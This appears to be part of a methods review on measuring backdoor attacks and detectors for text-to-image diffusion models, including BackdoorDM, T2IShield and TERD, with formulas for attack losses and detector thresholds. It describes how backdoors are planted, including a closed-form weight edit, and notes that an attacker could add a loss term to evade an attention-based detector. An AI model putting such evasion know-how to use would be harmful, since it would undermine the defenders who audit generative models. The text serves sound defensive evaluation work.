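| BadT2I | 1.5 | 91.30 | 90.68 | 84.82 |
| Rickrolling | 2.0 | 95.50 | 62.89 | 86.94 |
| BadT2I | 2.0 | 89.80 | 91.30 | 88.11 |

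With styles, Rickrolling's ASR is again higher than BadT2I's, by 5 or 6 points, and its PSR is lower by 25 points or more, a much milder trade-off than with objects. Rickrolling's style backdoor targets the user's own prompt with an attribute added, so far more of the content survives than in the object test. BadT2I also did far better with styles than with objects. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, its style backdoor worked in 89.8% of cases and its object backdoor in 8.3%, so a single success rate can't describe both.

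Black and white is an unusually easy style to judge. The red, green and blue values of every pixel in a grayscale picture are equal, so a short program can measure how far a picture departs from grayscale without relying on a model. This measurement would be a useful check on GPT-4o's answers, but there is no such test for painting styles or moods.

In *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet18, a small image classifier, to recognize the style they were testing. For training data, they used a clean Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate pictures from 10,000 captions in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, both as written and with a phrase naming the style. The classifier told the two groups apart with more than 98% accuracy. They counted a triggered picture as a success if the classifier assigned it to the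 style.

This classifier takes little compute to run, and its weights don't change. Its training data also define success sensibly, since the attack must produce what the clean model would have produced if the user had openly asked for the style. But the 98% accuracy figure applies only to pictures from a clean model. Even there, if styled and ordinary pictures are equally common and all the errors fall on the ordinary ones, the classifier could wrongly assign almost 4% of those to the style. Triggered pictures from a damaged model may look like neither group, so the classifier's accuracy on them is unknown.

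PSR becomes ambiguous if the style changes the content. Suppose the user asks for a red umbrella and the backdoor makes the picture black and white. The answer to "Is the umbrella red?" is no, so the attack scores lower on preservation even though it did what the attacker intended. A brown dog that looks black in grayscale could produce the opposite error. Van Gogh's style, one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, may add swirling skies and fields to a scene that had neither. Whether those additions count as damage or as part of the style depends on how each is defined.

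To estimate the highest PSR that any attack with a given target could reach, an evaluator can give the clean model the same prompts with "in black and white" or "in the style of Van Gogh" written out, then score the images with the same questions. If that maximum is 70%, an attack with a PSR of 66% has preserved nearly everything it could. Rickrolling's 66% looks poor mainly because BadT2I reached 91% with the same target.

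### When a clean model also draws the target

A success rate counts every picture that shows the target. If the target is a common object, some of those pictures would have shown it even without a backdoor.

Suppose an attacker wants a car in every triggered picture, and the test prompts describe city streets. A clean model draws a car in 70% of them, and the backdoored model in 85%. Reporting an ASR of 85% would make the attack look strong, although it added only 15 percentage points. The more informative figure is the share of pictures that the backdoor changed among those that would otherwise have had no car. If $p_0$ is the clean model's rate and $p_1$ the backdoored model's, this is

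$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}=\frac{0.85-0.70}{1-0.70}=0.5$$

The formula assumes that the backdoor never removes a car that would otherwise have appeared. An evaluator who runs both models with the same prompts and starting noise can also count the changed pictures directly.

Without the baseline, a defense that completely removed the backdoor's effect would appear to fail. The judge would still find cars in 70% of the triggered pictures, as it would for a normal model, so measured ASR would fall only from 85% to 70%.

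Selecting the test cases carefully reduces the problem. *BadToken* (2025) describes an attack on models that caption pictures and answer questions about them. To test whether a backdoor changed "dog" to "cat" in the answers, it used 100 pictures per dataset whose correct description mentioned a dog, and someone checked by hand that none contained a cat. For the attack that adds a word, it used a random sample of pictures. With an image generator, the evaluator can exclude prompts that mention cats but can't check the pictures in advance, and a prompt for a cozy living room may well produce a cat. The evaluator therefore still needs to run the clean model.

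The clean model should receive the prompts with the trigger included, because even a single Cyrillic letter may change the picture without a backdoor. Jiang and colleagues consider ordinary words such as "McDonald" and "teddy bear" as triggers, and list advertising among the possible targets. If an attacker used "McDonald" to insert fast food into pictures as advertising, a clean model would presumably draw fast food for many of the same prompts.

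Jiang and colleagues split a backdoor between a text encoder and a denoising network, aiming at developers who download these parts separately and combine them. The altered encoder responds to the trigger by replacing the first vector of the embedding with one whose elements are all 2, and the altered network produces the target when it receives that vector. Each half is meant to stay dormant when the other part is clean, so the evaluation needs another control that runs triggered prompts through each pairing of an altered part with a clean one. An evaluator who tested the altered encoder with a standard denoising network would measure a success rate close to the baseline and wrongly conclude that the encoder was safe.

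### Bias as a target

The baseline matters most when no single picture is wrong. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) plant backdoors of this kind in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*. Their backdoors keep everything the prompt mentions and change features it leaves open. A prompt for a doctor reading a chart doesn't specify the doctor's sex, age or skin color, so an attacker can shift any of these and the picture will still match the prompt. Naseh and colleagues report that the biases they chose became 4 to 8 times as strong, and that an attack cost between $12 and $18.

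PSR does not help here, because a judge asked only about the contents of the prompt will answer yes to every question. It also misses advertising. If a triggered café scene has a soft-drink logo on the wall, all the requested objects are still present and PSR is 100%. To find additions, the evaluator would have to ask the judge what the picture contains that the prompt did not mention, and compare the answers with those for the clean model.

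ASR is also misleading when a clean model would often produce the target anyway. Suppose a clean model draws a man for 70% of prompts about doctors and the backdoored model does so for 90%. Scoring each picture by the question "Is the doctor a man?" gives an ASR of 90%, but most of those pictures would have shown a man without the backdoor, and no one can tell which ones it affected. The backdoor exists only as a difference between the two models' output distributions. Averaging over many prompts can hide that difference, because a shift toward men in one profession can cancel a shift toward women in another.

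The size of a bias can be reported as a ratio or a difference, and the two can give very different impressions. The ratio $p_1/p_0$ cannot exceed $1/p_0$, so a feature can become 4 times as common only if at most a quarter of the clean model's pictures had it, and 8 times only if at most an eighth did. Naseh and colleagues' factors, if they refer to shares of pictures, therefore describe features that were fairly rare to begin with. In the example of the doctors, the factor could not exceed 1.43 even if the backdoor made every doctor a man. Reporting both $p_0$ and $p_1$ avoids the problem.

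*Manipulating and Mitigating Generative Model Biases without Retraining* (2024) draws the line between bias and backdoor differently, treating backdoors as extreme manipulation of a model's biases. One of its examples is BAGM, a set of three attacks that shift pictures toward popular brands, each targeting a different stage of a text-to-image system. On this view, object replacement is the limiting case, in which the share of pictures with the target goes from near zero to near one. This is useful because bias and backdoors can then be measured on the same scale. Every target has a clean rate and a triggered rate, and the difference between them is the effect of the backdoor.

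*Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) uses backdoors to test measures of bias. The true bias of an ordinary model is unknown, so nobody can tell whether a measure of it is accurate. A researcher who plants a bias knows its direction and can check whether the measure responds. An evaluator could test a judge the same way, by mixing pictures so that exactly 60% of them show the feature in question. The judge should then find the feature in close to 60% of the pictures.

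### How far to trust the judge

Comparing the judge's answers with those of people on a sample of the same pictures gives the share of real targets it recognizes, $a$, and the share of pictures without the target for which it wrongly answers yes, $b$. If the true success rate is $p$, the judge will report

$$q=a\,p+b\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose the judge recognizes 95% of cats and sees a cat in 5% of pictures without one. EvilEdit's reported 61.1% then corresponds to a true rate of 62.3%, which is close to the reported figure. BadT2I's 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 2.0 corresponds to only 3.7%. DreamBooth's 4.4% on the same model is below the judge's 5% false-positive rate, so the backdoor may not work at all. A judge accurate enough to compare strong attacks can therefore be too inaccurate to support a claim that a defense has reduced ASR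 to 3%. The evaluator can easily estimate the false-positive rate $b$ by running the judge on pictures from a clean model.

The judge's errors also affect measurements of bias. If its error rates are the same for the clean and the backdoored model, the measured difference between the two shares is $a-b$ times the true difference, which makes a small bias harder to find. This assumption needs checking, because a judge may recognize men in pictures of doctors more reliably than women, or do worse on the blurred pictures that a defense produces. The human check should therefore cover every attack and every defense, including pictures on which the judge seems certain. People may disagree about features such as ethnicity, which limits how well any judge can do.

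BackdoorDM's results provide some indirect evidence that GPT-4o's answers track real quality. BiBadDiff, whose FID already indicated heavy damage to the model, got an ACC of only 19.48%, while every other attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored at least 70%. This suggests that ACC reflects large differences in quality, but it is weak evidence about small ones. The two style attacks have a higher ACC than textual inversion, which left ordinary pictures almost unchanged. Backdoors are unlikely to have improved the model, so gaps of a point or two in ACC probably don't reflect real differences in quality.

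The wording of the questions is another source of error. "Is there a cat?" may get a different answer from "Is the main animal a cat?", and when a judge answers ten questions about a picture at once, one answer may influence the next. Asking each question in several versions shows how much the scores depend on wording, and this variation should be reported. If rewording changes ASR by 5 points, a 3-point difference between two defenses is too small to interpret.

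The judge may refuse to answer for some targets. Jiang and colleagues include harmful content among an attacker's realistic goals, and commercial models often decline to describe such pictures. Suppose a backdoor succeeds every time but the judge refuses to answer for 30% of the pictures. ASR is then 70% if the evaluation script counts refusals as a no, and 100% if it drops those pictures. The number of refusals therefore has to be reported with the ASR.

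A frozen classifier such as ViT will still assign the same label to the same picture in ten years, whether or not the label is correct. GPT-4o runs on the servers of OpenAI, which has released several dated versions under that name. A paper that gives only the name "GPT-4o" therefore doesn't identify the judge completely, and once OpenAI withdraws the version used, nobody can repeat the measurement. In the abstract of BackdoorDM's published version, Lin and colleagues describe the method as based on a multimodal large language model in general. Another model could replace GPT-4o, but its scores would not be comparable with the old ones until someone had run both judges on the same pictures.

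The model card lists GPT-4o's evaluation logs for each method among the released files, so other researchers can check its answers even if they can't query the model again. Two entries in the card need such a check. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, BadT2I's patch attack and textual inversion both have an ASR of 67.7% and a PSR of 67.09%, although they are different attacks with different targets. EvilEdit's ACC and PSR on that model are both 76.60%. These matches could be a coincidence, but copying errors are more likely, at least in the first case.

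Researchers could find such an error in the logs, but to see how a different judge would score the pictures, they need the pictures themselves, along with the exact questions, the version of the judge and the date of the test. They could also score everything a second time with an open-weight multimodal model, which no company can withdraw. It would make sense to start the human check with any attack on which the two judges differed as widely as GPT-4o and ViT did on EvilEdit.

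## Scoring a detector: thresholds, false alarms and sample size

A detector can miss a trigger or flag a clean prompt, and a single success figure usually leaves out one of these errors. Most detectors score each input and flag it if the score falls on the suspicious side of a threshold. Published results therefore depend on the choice of threshold and clean inputs as well as on how the score is calculated.

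### Missed triggers and false alarms

The usual convention calls triggered inputs positive and clean inputs negative. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags. The true negative rate is the share of clean inputs that it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, so these two add up to 100%. For a score $s$ that rises with suspicion and a threshold $\tau$,

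$$\mathrm{TPR}(\tau)=P(s>\tau\mid\text{triggered}),\qquad \mathrm{FAR}(\tau)=P(s>\tau\mid\text{clean})$$

Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false alarm rate. A detector that flagged everything would have a true positive rate of 100%, so a true positive rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

Readers also need to check which class a paper calls positive. In *TERD*, a method that reconstructs triggers in the starting noise, Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) reverse the usual names, so their "true positive rate" is the share of clean inputs or models that the detector classifies correctly. When they tested Elijah on models attacked with TrojDiff, it had a true positive rate of 0% and a true negative rate of 100%, which means it flagged every model, clean or not. A reader who assumed the usual definitions would conclude that Elijah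 missed every backdoor and flagged no clean models.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

A detector with a high AUC can still be useless at low false alarm rates. Suppose 2% of clean prompts score higher than every triggered prompt, and the other 98% score lower. The AUC is 0.98, yet the detector catches no triggered prompts at any threshold with a false alarm rate below 2%.

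AUC also leaves out whether the detector's actual threshold is any good. Many papers therefore add precision, the share of flagged inputs that really carry a trigger, and combine it with recall in the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A detector can have a high AUC and a very low F1. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced FTT, which flags a prompt if its cross-attention maps are too alike. In *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the same team tested FTT on IBA, an attack whose trigger is a sentence structure. FTT had an AUC of 94% but an F1 of 0.71%. Half of the prompts carried a trigger, so an F1 that low means FTT caught fewer than 1% of the triggered prompts. Its scores separated triggered prompts from clean ones well,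 but the threshold was in the wrong place.

On a test set where half the prompts contain a trigger, flagging every prompt gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. Few papers report this baseline. The better version of Dynamic Attention Analysis, which tracks how attention maps change during denoising, scored below it against BadT2I, with an F1 of 60%.

### When triggered prompts are rare

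Researchers usually test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, but almost all the prompts that a real service receives are clean. If a share $\pi$ of prompts carries a trigger, the number of false alarms for each real catch is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FAR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}$$

A detector that catches 90% of triggered prompts and flags 10% of clean ones has a precision of 90% on a balanced test set. On a service where one prompt in 10,000 carries a trigger, a million prompts would include 100 triggered ones, and the detector would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 99,990 of the 999,900 clean prompts, or about 1,100 false alarms for each triggered prompt it catches.

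To get down to one false alarm per catch, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. The rates of published detectors are often far higher. On VillanDiffusion, FTT had a recall of 95.8% and a precision of 66.1%. If the test had equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, FTT flagged about 49% of the clean ones. With one triggered prompt in 10,000, that rate would produce about 5,100 false alarms per catch.

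The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged prompt. Most services could not refuse 10% of ordinary requests, but they might accept a slower second check. T2IShield's second check repeatedly cuts the prompt in half and generates new pictures to find the part that carries the trigger. If no part does, it clears the prompt. Wang and colleagues measured about 39 seconds per prompt for this check and 14 seconds for generating the original picture. In the example, checking every alarm would add about 1,100 hours of computing to the 3,900 hours needed for a million pictures. At FTT's false alarm rate on VillanDiffusion, the checks would take longer than generating all the pictures.

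The share of prompts that contain a trigger varies. It might be one in 100 if the trigger is a common phrase such as "beautiful cat", or if the attacker sends triggered prompts in bulk. The detector in the example would then raise 11 false alarms for every triggered prompt it caught. If the model has no backdoor, every alarm is false, and most operators who install a detector as a precaution probably have such a model.

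The false alarm rate can also depend on the model. FTT's precision and recall imply that, with the same threshold, it flagged about 8% of clean prompts on the Rickrolling models and 49% on the VillanDiffusion models. This is probably because VillanDiffusion fine-tunes the denoising network, here on face pictures, which can change the attention maps for ordinary prompts too. Operators should therefore measure the false alarm rate on their own model and their own users' prompts.

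### Where the threshold comes from

Researchers can set a detector's threshold using clean data alone, attacks they already know, or the same attack they test the detector on. The last option requires examples of the attack, which a defender facing an unknown attack does not have. A result obtained that way shows only how well the score could work with an ideal threshold.

A defender with only clean data can still choose the false alarm rate in advance. To flag 1% of clean prompts, the defender scores a large sample of them and sets the threshold so that 1% fall on the suspicious side. Clean data can't show how many triggered prompts the detector will catch, but the false alarm rate holds as long as future clean prompts resemble the sample. With a threshold set this way, FTT would have caught far more of IBA's triggered prompts than the fewer than 1% it caught with its fixed threshold. Its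 AUC of 94% guarantees that a threshold with a 10% false alarm rate catches at least 41% of them.

The number of clean samples limits how low the false-alarm rate can go. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alters each input slightly, generates several pictures and flags the input if the pictures are too similar. By default, it sets the threshold by generating a picture from each of 20 clean inputs, calculating each picture's average similarity to the others and taking the highest average.

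Even if those averages behaved like 20 independent detection scores, a new clean input would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of scoring above the highest of them. With an unlucky sample, the true false alarm rate could be 14%. The averages also compare pictures from different inputs, while the detection score compares pictures from altered copies of one input, so the rule does not fix the false alarm rate.

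Guan and colleagues found that UFID did slightly worse with a very large number of clean samples, and suggest that the extra samples add noise. A simpler explanation is that the threshold is the maximum score among the clean samples, so adding samples can only raise it or leave it unchanged. With a higher threshold, more triggered inputs would go undetected.

Mo and colleagues use a similar rule for model-level detection. They run TERD on 100 clean models and calculate two numbers from each reconstructed trigger. TERD then flags any model for which either number is more than three standard deviations above the clean average. If the numbers were normally distributed, each would exceed its limit in about 0.1% of clean models. Mo and colleagues do not say whether these 100 models are separate from the 100 clean models in the test. If they are the same, part of the perfect result is automatic,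 because at most 10 of any 100 values can lie that far above their own mean.

A threshold based on known attacks can catch more triggers, but it may not work for other attacks. In an appendix to T2IShield, Wang and colleagues set FTT's threshold on one attack and tested it on another. They report precision and recall, which give the false alarm rates below if the test sets were balanced.

| Threshold set on | Tested on | Triggered prompts caught | Clean prompts flagged |
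|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Rickrolling | 94% | 0.3% |
| Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | 71% | 11% |
| VillanDiffusion | Rickrolling | 98% | 9% |
| VillanDiffusion | VillanDiffusion | 98% | 57% |

The paper calls the generalization promising, and its F1 scores support that, with all four between 77% and 97%. But an operator who had prepared for Rickrolling would have missed 29% of VillanDiffusion's triggers, and one who had prepared for VillanDiffusion would have flagged more than half of the clean prompts on such a model.

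Different threshold rules can also distort a comparison between detectors. For Dynamic Attention Analysis, Wang and colleagues chose the threshold using other backdoors planted with the five attacks used in the test. They kept FTT's threshold at 2.5, the value from T2IShield, where FTT was tested on only two of those attacks. The better version of Dynamic Attention Analysis beat FTT by 38 percentage points in average F1 but by less than 8 in average AUC, so much of the F1 lead may come from the thresholds. For attacks their method had not seen in training, Wang and colleagues reported only AUC, so the results don't show whether its threshold would transfer.

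### How many independent tests there are

Even a perfect score leaves room for error. If a detector misses each trigger with probability $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest miss rate compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

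A detector with no misses in 100 trials could therefore still have an actual miss rate of about 3%. The same formula applies to false alarms. Showing that a detector's false alarm rate is below the 0.009% in the earlier example would take about 33,000 clean prompts with no alarms. T2IShield's test set had 3,000. If a detector had flagged none of them, its actual false alarm rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 11 false alarms for every correct detection.

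All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and prompts tested on the same backdoored model are not. They share a trigger, a target and a set of altered weights, so if the detector fails on one of them, it will probably fail on many others. Statisticians call such groups clusters. For clusters of $m$ prompts whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$ within each cluster, $n$ prompts carry about as much information as

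$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 400 prompts from four backdoored models, 100 from each. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 37 independent tests, and zero misses would allow a miss rate of about 8%. If the detector always succeeds or fails on a model as a whole, the correlation is 1 and there are only four tests, which would allow a miss rate of 53%.

T2IShield's detection rates vary with the trigger. Its second detector, CDA, is a classifier trained on the covariance of the attention maps. On VillanDiffusion, it caught all the prompts with the triggers "mignneko" and "[trigger]", 97% with "kitty" and 83% with "anonymous", for an average of 95%. If half of the 3,000 triggered test prompts came from VillanDiffusion and were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 94% to 96%. Treating the four triggers as the independent units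 gives a rough interval from 82% to 100%, which is a better guide to performance on an untested trigger.

Testing more prompts on the same models can't narrow that range much. For input-level detection, Mo and colleagues calculated their rates from 50,000 noise samples. That is more than enough to measure TERD's performance on one trigger, but it provides almost no information about its performance on others.

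A model-level detector returns one verdict per model, so the sample size is the number of separately trained models. Mo and colleagues tested 100 clean and 120 backdoored models, a large sample for this field, and reported no errors. If the results are treated as independent, the 95% upper confidence bounds are 3.0% for the false alarm rate and 2.5% for the miss rate. If one in 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, a 3% false alarm rate would mean wrongly rejecting about 30 clean models for each backdoored one caught.

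The backdoored models also form clusters. There are 20 models for each of six settings, and for BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10 the six settings combine two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, with three targets. The 120 models show convincingly that TERD's result doesn't depend on random variation between training runs. But they cover only two triggers, and detecting both is compatible with a miss rate of up to 78% across possible triggers.

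### Comparing the published protocols

The table also includes NaviT2I, a 2025 detector that looks for unusual changes in the network's activations early in denoising, according to *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Its row describes a later test from *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which used NaviT2I as a baseline. DiffusionDB is a collection of prompts written by real users.

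| Detector | Clean set | Backdoored models or triggers | Threshold rule | Reported metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERD, inputs | Plain noise; rates calculated over 50,000 samples | Six settings per attack, three attacks | Flag noise that fits the reconstructed trigger better than plain noise | Shares of clean and triggered inputs classified correctly |
| TERD, models | 100 models | 120 models, 20 per setting | Learned from 5 clean and 50 backdoored models, or clean mean plus 3 standard deviations | Shares of clean and backdoored models classified correctly |
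| T2IShield | 3,000 DiffusionDB prompts | Eight test triggers, two attacks | Known attacks: best average F1 (FTT) or a trained classifier (CDA) | Precision, recall, F1 |
| UFID | 1,000 noise samples, or captions from a 10% test split | One trigger per attack, five attacks | Highest average similarity among 20 clean samples | Precision, recall, AUC |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis | Triggered prompts with the trigger removed | 10 test models, five attacks | Chosen on 20 other models with the same attacks | F1, AUC |
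| NaviT2I, as a baseline in 2026 | 1,000 DiffusionDB prompts per attack | Six triggers, five attacks | – | Accuracy |

Hardly any figure in one row can be compared with a figure in another. TERD's perfect scores cover only noise triggers, not prompts. T2IShield and Dynamic Attention Analysis both report F1 scores for prompts, but they use different mixes of attacks and different clean prompts. Removing the trigger from each triggered prompt gives pairs with the same content, so a detector can't succeed just by recognizing a subject. However, the resulting false alarm rate applies to those trigger-free prompts, not to what users normally type. Wang and colleagues also dropped triggered prompts when the attack failed, so recall in Dynamic Attention Analysis covers only successful attacks.

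The UFID paper compares UFID with T2IShield using figures copied from the T2IShield paper, because the code was unavailable. Those figures come from DiffusionDB prompts, while UFID's come from captions of face pictures, so the comparison can't support Guan and colleagues' claim in the UFID paper that the two perform similarly.

The precision and recall in UFID's paper may not have their usual meaning. In one test on CIFAR-10, UFID had a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.67 and an AUC of 1.00. With equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, that precision and recall would imply a false alarm rate of 17%, and the AUC could then be no higher than 0.94. The figures are consistent if precision and recall are averages over the clean and triggered classes. In that case, UFID may have caught every trigger and flagged two thirds of the clean inputs, or missed two thirds of the triggers and flagged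 no clean inputs, because both results give the same averages.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a detector classifies correctly, has a similar weakness. On a balanced test set, a detector with 95% accuracy might catch 90% of triggered prompts with no false alarms, or catch all of them and flag 10% of clean prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were triggered, the second detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms per catch, while a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

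Comparisons between detectors are safest when one team ran them all on the same models and prompts, using AUC or the true positive rate at a fixed false alarm rate. If researchers published each test prompt's score and the model it came from, others could calculate either measure and account for the clustering of scores by model.

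## BackdoorDM: what it contains and what it found

Lin and colleagues built BackdoorDM to run attacks and defenses for diffusion models in one codebase and score them with the same metrics. It contains nine attacks, four defenses and three visualization tools, and they call it the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind. They posted the preprint in February 2025, revised it in July, and then published it in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track. The attack results are detailed enough to be useful, but the defense results are less detailed, and one of the defense tables probably contains an error.

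### Attacks, defenses and data

Four of the attacks put the trigger in the starting noise: BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, InviBackdoor and VillanDiffusion, which also has a version for captions. The other five target text-to-image models: Rickrolling, BadT2I, BiBadDiff, EvilEdit and a personalization attack with two variants, textual inversion and DreamBooth.

Two of the defenses, Elijah and TERD, target noise triggers. Elijah tries to remove the backdoor, while TERD only detects suspicious inputs and models. The other two work on prompts. T2IShield detects triggers from cross-attention maps and then tries to disable them. Textual perturbation changes the wording of every prompt before it reaches the model.

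Each of BackdoorDM's four defenses examines either the noise or the prompt, so it only makes sense to pair it with attacks that use the same input. Two defenses apply to the four noise attacks and the other two to the five text attacks, which gives 18 meaningful pairs out of a possible 36.

For models that don't take prompts, Lin and colleagues use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small images in 10 categories, and CelebA-HQ, which has 30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. For the text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, they use a captioned version of CelebA-HQ, 40,000 captioned images from the web collection LAION, and 10,000 from MS-COCO.

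Every experiment ran on a single workstation graphics card and used less than 49 GB of its memory, so a small laboratory could repeat them. According to the model card that AlphaNeural reproduces, the released results follow the code's folder layout, and the benchmark's defense tools can load them directly. A team with a new defense can therefore test it on the same backdoored models instead of training its own, whose backdoors might differ in strength.

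### One loss for many attacks

Lin and colleagues describe the attacks with a single training loss that has a text-backdoor term, a noise-backdoor term and a utility term. In simplified notation,

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+\lambda_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{noise}}+\lambda_3\,\mathcal L_{\text{utility}}$$

where the weights $\lambda$ set how much each goal counts. An attack that uses only a noise trigger has $\lambda_1=0$, and one that uses only a text trigger has $\lambda_2=0$.

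The text-backdoor term makes the model treat a triggered prompt as if it were the attacker's prompt. For an attack such as BadT2I, it is the average of

$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_{\text{trigger}})-\epsilon_{\text{clean}}(x_t,t,c_{\text{target}})\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network under attack, $\epsilon_{\text{clean}}$ is a frozen clean copy, and $c_{\text{trigger}}$ and $c_{\text{target}}$ are the embeddings of the triggered prompt and a prompt for the target. Rickrolling compares the embeddings directly because it changes only the text encoder.

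The noise-backdoor term does the same for the starting noise. It is the average of

$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t)-\epsilon'\rVert^2$$

where $x'_t$ is a noised copy of the target image with the trigger mixed in, and $\epsilon'$ is the true noise plus the correction that steers the sampler from the trigger to the target.

The utility term keeps ordinary outputs intact. It is usually the normal training loss $\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2$ on clean images, or the distance to the frozen clean copy on ordinary prompts. Without it, the network could reduce the other two terms by producing the target for every input.

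Attacks that don't train on an explicit sum can still fit this description. BiBadDiff, for example, only poisons the data. If a share $p$ of the pictures is poisoned, the ordinary loss is $p$ times the average loss over poisoned pictures plus $1-p$ times the average loss over clean ones, so $p$ and $1-p$ are the weights.

EvilEdit needs no training, but it too balances a backdoor term against a utility term. Let $W^*$ be a clean cross-attention matrix, $a$ the trigger's embedding and $b$ the target's. In its simplest form, the edit minimizes

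$$\lVert Wa-W^*b\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W^*\rVert^2$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W=W^*+\frac{W^*(b-a)\,a^T}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

For any other word with embedding $v$, the output changes by an amount proportional to $a^Tv$. Words whose embeddings are orthogonal to the trigger's are unaffected, and words similar to the trigger shift toward the target. An attack can therefore leave most prompts unaffected and still damage those close to the trigger, which a random sample of test prompts would rarely include.

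The loss has terms for making the trigger work and keeping the model useful, but none for avoiding detection. An attacker who knew that T2IShield was in use could add a term that penalizes the attention maps it flags. The benchmark has no results for that case.

### The questions behind the scores

To calculate ACC, GPT-4o checks for details such as number and color as well as objects. In one of the worked examples that Lin and colleagues give it, the prompt is for three black dogs running on a beach. GPT-4o checks whether the picture contains a dog, three dogs, three black dogs and a beach, then divides the number of yes answers by four.

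Because the first three questions overlap, the dogs count three times as much as the beach. A picture of three black dogs on grass scores 75%, and a picture of an empty beach scores 25%. This weighting is reasonable if the dogs matter most to the user, but it makes ACC fall most sharply when a model leaves out the main subject.

PSR uses a different list of questions for each type of target. If the target is a patch, GPT-4o goes through all four questions. If the target is a black-and-white picture, the example drops the question about color and keeps those about whether there is a dog, whether there are three dogs and whether there is a beach, so an attack doesn't lose points for turning something gray. If the backdoor replaces the dogs, only the beach question remains, so the picture scores either 0% or 100%.

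Because the lists differ, PSRs for objects and styles are on different scales. Rickrolling's rise from 5.5% with objects to 66% with styles is too large for the questions alone to explain, but they could explain smaller gaps between target types.

GPT-4o writes the questions, answers them and calculates the score in the same response. Two pictures made from the same prompt can therefore receive different questions, which adds noise to comparisons between attacks. An evaluator could avoid this by generating one list of questions per prompt, checking it by hand and using it for every attack and defense. A short script could then calculate the score.

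BackdoorDM also computes ACC with the classifier ViT, but this version measures only whether ViT recognizes the requested object. Lin and colleagues collect all the labels that fit the object and count an ordinary picture as correct if ViT assigns one of them. For the beach prompt, a picture of one white dog in a kitchen would count as fully correct, although GPT-4o would give it only 25%. Unlike the two versions of ASR, the two versions of ACC therefore can't be used to check each other.

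### The same attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.0

Every attack that Lin and colleagues ran on both versions of Stable Diffusion had a lower success rate on version 2.0. The table gives GPT-4o's scores in percent, as reproduced by AlphaNeural.

| Attack and target | ASR, 1.5 | ASR, 2.0 | ACC, 1.5 | ACC, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, style | 96.30 | 95.50 | 86.18 | 86.94 |
| BadT2I, style | 91.30 | 89.80 | 84.82 | 88.11 |
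| EvilEdit, object | 61.10 | 52.60 | 83.01 | 76.60 |
| Rickrolling, object | 96.80 | 83.70 | 83.41 | 85.19 |
| Textual inversion, object | 88.70 | 67.70 | 84.27 | 85.77 |
| BadT2I, patch | 99.60 | 67.70 | 84.51 | 90.85 |
| BadT2I, object | 40.30 | 8.30 | 83.94 | 85.42 |
| DreamBooth, object | 51.30 | 4.40 | 70.87 | 71.27 |

The style backdoors hardly changed, while DreamBooth and BadT2I's object backdoor almost stopped working. ACC rose for every attack except EvilEdit, which suggests the newer model follows prompts slightly better.

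The results suggest that an attack's published settings don't transfer reliably between models, not that Stable Diffusion 2.0 resists backdoors. The two versions use different text encoders, so learning rates and training times that suit one may not suit the other. An attacker who targets 2.0 would adjust them until the backdoor worked. Unreliable transfer matters to anyone who tests a defense on a new generator. On the DreamBooth model for 2.0, for example, a defense would have almost nothing to remove.

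BadT2I's patch backdoor and textual inversion have identical entries for 2.0, and the results for 1.5 don't settle which is right. If successful pictures preserved as much of the prompt on 2.0 as on 1.5, PSR should be about 90% for the patch and about 45% for textual inversion. The shared figure of 67.09% is about equally far from both.

### Defenses against noise triggers

TERD had the best results of the four defenses. On three attacks, it classified every triggered and clean noise sample correctly. Mo and colleagues, who built TERD for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, had reported similar results on those attacks, so this is useful confirmation from another team using its own models.

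However, the repetition covers few triggers. Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with different poisoning ratios used a grey box for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion and a picture of Hello Kitty for TrojDiff. If they used the same triggers to test TERD, the perfect score comes from two conspicuous patterns, and TERD's original tests already included the grey box.

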